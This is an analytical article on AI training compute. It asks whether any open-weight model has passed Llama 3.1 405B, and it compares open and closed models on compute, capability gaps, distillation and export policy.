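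A long gap between records isn't conclusive. Gemini 1.0 Ultra's estimated record lasted 14 months, until Grok 3 beat it by a factor of seven or more. Records come in jumps because companies add chips a cluster at a time, and the chips for another jump exist. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus II has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 400 trillion FLOP/s per H100, the whole site could perform 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about three months, though 凤凰网 reports that about 325,000 of its GPUs supply computing power to Anthropic under an agreement.

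There are also reasons to expect slower growth. Longer training runs have contributed about 1.4× a year to growth, and Epoch AI thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would fall from 4.8× to about 3.4× a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5× a year since 2024, compared with about 6× in 2023. Kaplan's statement about the 2026 Claude models also suggests that a company can now keep its models among the most capable without using close to the record amount of compute.

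You expected no pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. A trend line that starts at Grok 4 and grows 5× a year passes that level in December 2025. In the forum discussion started by backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that a run Anthropic has put off until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If he is right, if the model comes out in mid-2027, and if no larger run appears first, record training compute will have tripled in two years. That growth rate, 1.7× a year, is about the same as Meta's between the 405B model and Behemoth.

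## Has any open-weight model used more compute since?

Probably no open-weight model has used more compute since Llama 3.1 405B. As of December 2026, no published figure for another open-weight model exceeds the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used to train it. The model most likely to have used more is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 with a model card that doesn't include a token count. Elon Musk has also promised to release the weights of xAI's Grok 3, which used about nine times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, but xAI doesn't appear to have done so.

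### The largest open-weight models

The table lists major open-weight releases by the date their weights became available. The compute totals come from Epoch AI, and those for the older models are from its October 2025 table.

| Model | Weights released | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
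| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1× |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | July 2024 | – | – | – | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.55× |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.09× |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 22 billion | 235 billion | about 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.13× |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.08× |
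| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 5.1 billion | 117 billion | – | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.13× |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | August 2025 | – | – | – | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.8× |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | – | – | – | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.12× |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.15× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | over 32 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.26× |
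| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion | – | – | – |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many total parameters as the 405B model but took about a quarter of the compute. DeepSeek's model card says only that it trained on "more than 32T" tokens, which gives at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure corresponds to 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

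Kimi K2.5's total covers two rounds of training. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion tokens for the original model, which comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Moonshot then trained the model on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images. By the same rule, the two rounds together come to 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure.

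The figure for gpt-oss-120b can't come from the 6ND rule, because a model with 5.1 billion active parameters would need 160 trillion tokens to reach it. Epoch AI probably estimated it from hardware use instead. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours for the run, so each chip would have had to average about 650 trillion FLOP/s to reach the figure, two-thirds more than Meta measured for Behemoth. At Behemoth's speed per chip, the total would be 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI labels its figure "Confident", and the two totals differ by a factor of 1.7, which is within the range for that label.

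Several 2026 releases have no published compute estimate, including Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. To match the 405B model's record training compute, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens, as Scout was, would need about 158 billion active parameters. If it activated about 3% of its parameters for each token, as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro do, it would need about 5 trillion parameters in total. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 has 17 billion active parameters, so it would have needed over 370 trillion tokens.

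Alibaba has trained a larger model, Qwen3-Max, but offers it only as a service. Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its training compute.

### Grok 2 and Grok 3

Of the later open-weight models with a published compute estimate, Grok 2 comes closest to Llama 3.1 405B. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* confirms that its weights are on Hugging Face, under a license that forbids using them to train other large models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2's training took 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth less than the 405B model's. If the true figure is 27% higher than the estimate, Grok 2 used more compute. The released weights aren't enough to check this, because they show the model's size but not how many tokens it was trained on.

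Musk said at the time that xAI would open-source Grok 3 in about six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* (Musk's name for Grok 2). That would have been around February 2026.

### Could Kimi K3 have passed it?

Kimi K3 has more than twice as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists enough dimensions to check the model's total of 2.8 trillion parameters. Each of the 92 expert layers has 896 experts. If each expert has the usual three weight matrices, each 3,584 by 3,072, the experts hold 2.72 trillion parameters. Attention and the other parts can easily account for the rest.

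The number of tokens is harder to find. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article on the 47-page report that came with the weights, covers the architecture and reinforcement learning in detail but does not give a token count. The table shows the compute for several possible counts.

| Training tokens | Reason for considering it | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Llama 3.1 405B |
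|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | same as Kimi K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.26× |
| 33 trillion | same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.54× |
| 40 trillion | same as Llama 4 Scout | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.66× |
| 50 trillion | same tokens per active parameter as Kimi K2 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.83× |
| 61 trillion | needed to match the 405B model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1× |
| 70 trillion | same tokens per active parameter as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.15× |

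Kimi K3 very likely took more compute to train than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, since about 15.5 trillion training tokens would be enough to put it ahead. It probably also passed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which it would reach at 16 trillion tokens.

Passing the 405B model is less likely, because Moonshot AI would have had to train on about four times as many tokens as it used for Kimi K2, and more than any count in the table above. But this can't be ruled out, because Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models grew 3.1× a year from 2022 to 2025. A total between 2 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP seems most plausible.

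Moonshot AI also says that K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If K3 trained on 33 trillion tokens, it used about seven times as much compute as K2, and matching it with K2's design would take about 17 times K2's compute. The efficiency multiplier is useful for predicting capability, but it doesn't belong in a count of FLOP.

### An early sign in the GPU-hours

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after the 405B model and showed that Llama's lead in compute might not matter much. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million GPU-hours for pre-training V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China with slower links between chips. Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, 11.6 times as many.

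The 6ND rule gives almost the same ratio, 11.5. It also implies that the chips in both runs averaged about 340 trillion FLOP/s, so DeepSeek didn't get more arithmetic out of each chip per hour. It used fewer GPU-hours because its mixture-of-experts model needed about an eleventh of the arithmetic per token and was trained on slightly fewer tokens.

V3 was nevertheless the stronger model, scoring 132.3 on the October 2025 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 128.1 for the 405B model.

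### A wide gap in compute and a narrow one in capability

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones in both capability and training compute. It expected Llama 4 to narrow the gap, which was reasonable because Zuckerberg was then forecasting a tenfold increase in compute.

The compute gap between open and closed models has grown. When Meta released the 405B model, the largest known closed run was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with about 1.3 times as much compute. It is now Grok 4, with about 13 times as much. Gemini 1.0 Ultra had already exceeded the 405B model's total in December 2023, so if the 405B still holds the open-weight record, open models are three years behind in training compute. Releasing Behemoth wouldn't have narrowed the gap much, because its likely total is about a tenth of Grok 4's.

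Comparing open-weight models with Grok 4 may exaggerate the gap, since the largest model isn't always the best. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter article by Anson Ho, suggests that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. Anthropic's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models is about ten times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total training compute, and perhaps four or five times Kimi K3's.

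The gap in capability is a matter of months:

| Published | What Epoch AI compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months, or 7 points |
| May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| September 2026 | reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

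Seven points is about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI compares eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The rise from three months to four is too small to show a trend. The longer lags come from narrower tests, so open models may be weaker in those areas rather than further behind overall.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. In the first era, the 405B model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

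They conclude that the time open models take to match the first model of an era halves with each era, but this rests on only three eras and depends on the choice of starting model. For example, GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their own tests. Their measure also differs from Epoch AI's. Open models can match the first model of an era sooner while still trailing the newest closed model by the same number of months, because closed developers now release models more often.

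Benchmarks may also overstate the capabilities of open models. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could outscore Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they prefer Fable for their daily work. They point out that developers can train on tasks much like those in public tests.

### Do efficiency gains explain it?

Efficiency gains can explain why newer open models beat the 405B with far less compute. The fairest comparison uses scores from before fine-tuning, which exclude most of the effect of reinforcement learning:

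| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| MMLU | 85.2 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.6 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH | 53.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |

V4-Flash is the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models, with 13 billion active parameters. It beat the 405B model on all three tests, though it was trained with a fifteenth of the compute.

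The curves drawn earlier through the scores of Llama 3.1 70B and 405B give a rough estimate of the efficiency gain. To match V4-Pro, a model as efficient as those two would need 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP based on MATH, 2.8 × 10²⁶ based on MMLU and 8.1 × 10²⁶ based on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU figure is 29 times V4-Pro's training compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would have improved 23-fold in the 21 months between Llama 3.1 and V4-Pro, so ordinary progress would explain most of the difference. If it improves threefold a year, the gain would be only sevenfold, and something else would have to explain the rest.

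Progress looks slower in a comparison with Llama 4 Maverick. V4-Flash came out a year later and used about 11% more training compute. It scored 3.2 points higher on MMLU and 5.4 points higher on MMLU-Pro, but 3.8 points lower on MATH. Progress may look slower partly because Maverick was trained on Behemoth's outputs.

Efficiency gains don't explain why open models stay so close to closed ones, because closed developers benefit from them too. Suppose that everyone has the same methods, that efficiency improves sixfold a year and that closed developers use ten times as much compute. An open developer can match a closed model once methods have improved tenfold, which takes

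ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

or about 15 months. The measured lag is four. In four months, efficiency improves only 1.8-fold, so open developers would need another advantage worth a factor of about 5.5. With a lag of seven months, the factor would be 3.5.

### Learning from closed models

Training on the outputs of closed models could provide much of that advantage. Ho calls this the most convincing explanation for how developers with little compute keep up. This is a looser form of distillation than Meta used for Maverick, because the student model usually trains only on the text the closed model generates, not on its token probabilities.

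Ho estimates that about 4 billion tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training data, can transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Ho thinks MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens.

The student model still needs to be large enough. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5% for R1, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8%.

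Ho guesses that learning from closed models reduces the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. That fits the factor of 3.5 to 5.5 calculated above, although both estimates are rough. His evidence comes from a few cases that are hard to compare. For instance, the open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

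If a developer trains an open model on Claude's outputs, the model depends partly on compute that Anthropic paid for. The model's compute count excludes this, just as Maverick's count excludes the compute used to train Behemoth.

Copying closed developers' methods probably helps less. Ho points out that open and closed developers borrow ideas from each other, and open developers publish more of theirs. Kimi K3's attention design, for example, builds on work that DeepSeek published. Copying a method also takes time, because the developer has to work out the details and then train a new model.

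### What reinforcement learning adds

The 6ND rule leaves out reinforcement learning, which open-weight developers now use heavily. Moonshot AI created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual machines where a model can practice tasks) to train and test Kimi K3. It also trained nine teacher models for different skills and levels of effort, then distilled them into one.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that reinforcement learning has greatly improved capability with a moderate increase in compute. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 18% more than V3. Kimi K2 Thinking's total training compute is 40% higher than Kimi K2's. The May 2025 version of R1 scored 7.3 points higher than the original V3 on the October 2025 index, a bigger lead than V3 had over the 405B model.

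Extra compute on this scale would still leave the 405B model with the record. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro to match it, DeepSeek would have had to generate and train on about 72 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, more than twice as many as the model saw in pre-training.

Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. With its thinking mode off, V4-Pro scores 72.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49.0% for the finished 405B model. At maximum effort, V4-Pro scores 90.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, its score rises from 7.7% to 37.7%. The weights are the same in both modes, so even a complete count of training compute could not predict the difference.

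### Why nobody has clearly beaten the record

The 405B model's record has lasted partly because Meta stopped releasing the weights of its largest models. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay titled *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, but Muse Spark, which Meta released on April 8, 2026, is available only as a service. Epoch AI lists no training compute for it, so outsiders can no longer estimate the compute behind Meta's best model as they could for Llama. Muse Spark scores 154.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 152.7 for GLM-5.2, the highest-scoring open model in the same table, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

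According to Ho's article, Meta planned to "eventually" offer open versions of its new models. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters. Even if it used all of them for every token, it would have had to train on about 210 trillion tokens to match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

Most of the developers that still release large open models are Chinese and have less compute. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that US export controls introduced in 2022 have restricted these developers' access to advanced chips. According to Ho, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The shortage also gives a company a reason to release its weights, because other firms can then run the model for users it doesn't have the hardware to serve.

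In its Kimi K3 report, Moonshot AI argues that open developers have neglected pre-training. It says they have moved quickly on reinforcement learning and long reasoning, but most of their models have stayed near a trillion parameters, and they will fall further behind closed developers unless this changes. Moonshot built K3 to help change it. K3 has far more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but about a quarter as many active parameters, so it did not necessarily take more compute to train.

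### When a rule depends on the best open model

The difference between compute and capability has mattered for policy at least once. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule didn't apply to open-weight models, or to closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one. The department reasoned that there is little point in restricting a model if anyone can download a better one. It announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, shortly before companies would have had to comply.

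If "powerful" referred to training compute, the exemption made no practical difference at the time, because the 405B model's total was 38% of the threshold. It would have mattered if xAI had released Grok 3, whose estimated total is 3.5 times the threshold.

If the exemption had compared models by capability instead of compute, the most powerful open-weight model in January 2025 would have been a DeepSeek model trained with about a tenth of the 405B's compute. By 2026, judging by Epoch AI's general index, the exemption would have covered most closed models more than about four months old, including some trained with far more than 10²⁶ FLOP, such as Grok 4. Under the compute measure, the reference point might still be the 405B, which was released in July 2024 and which DeepSeek-V4-Flash outperforms with a fifteenth of the training compute.
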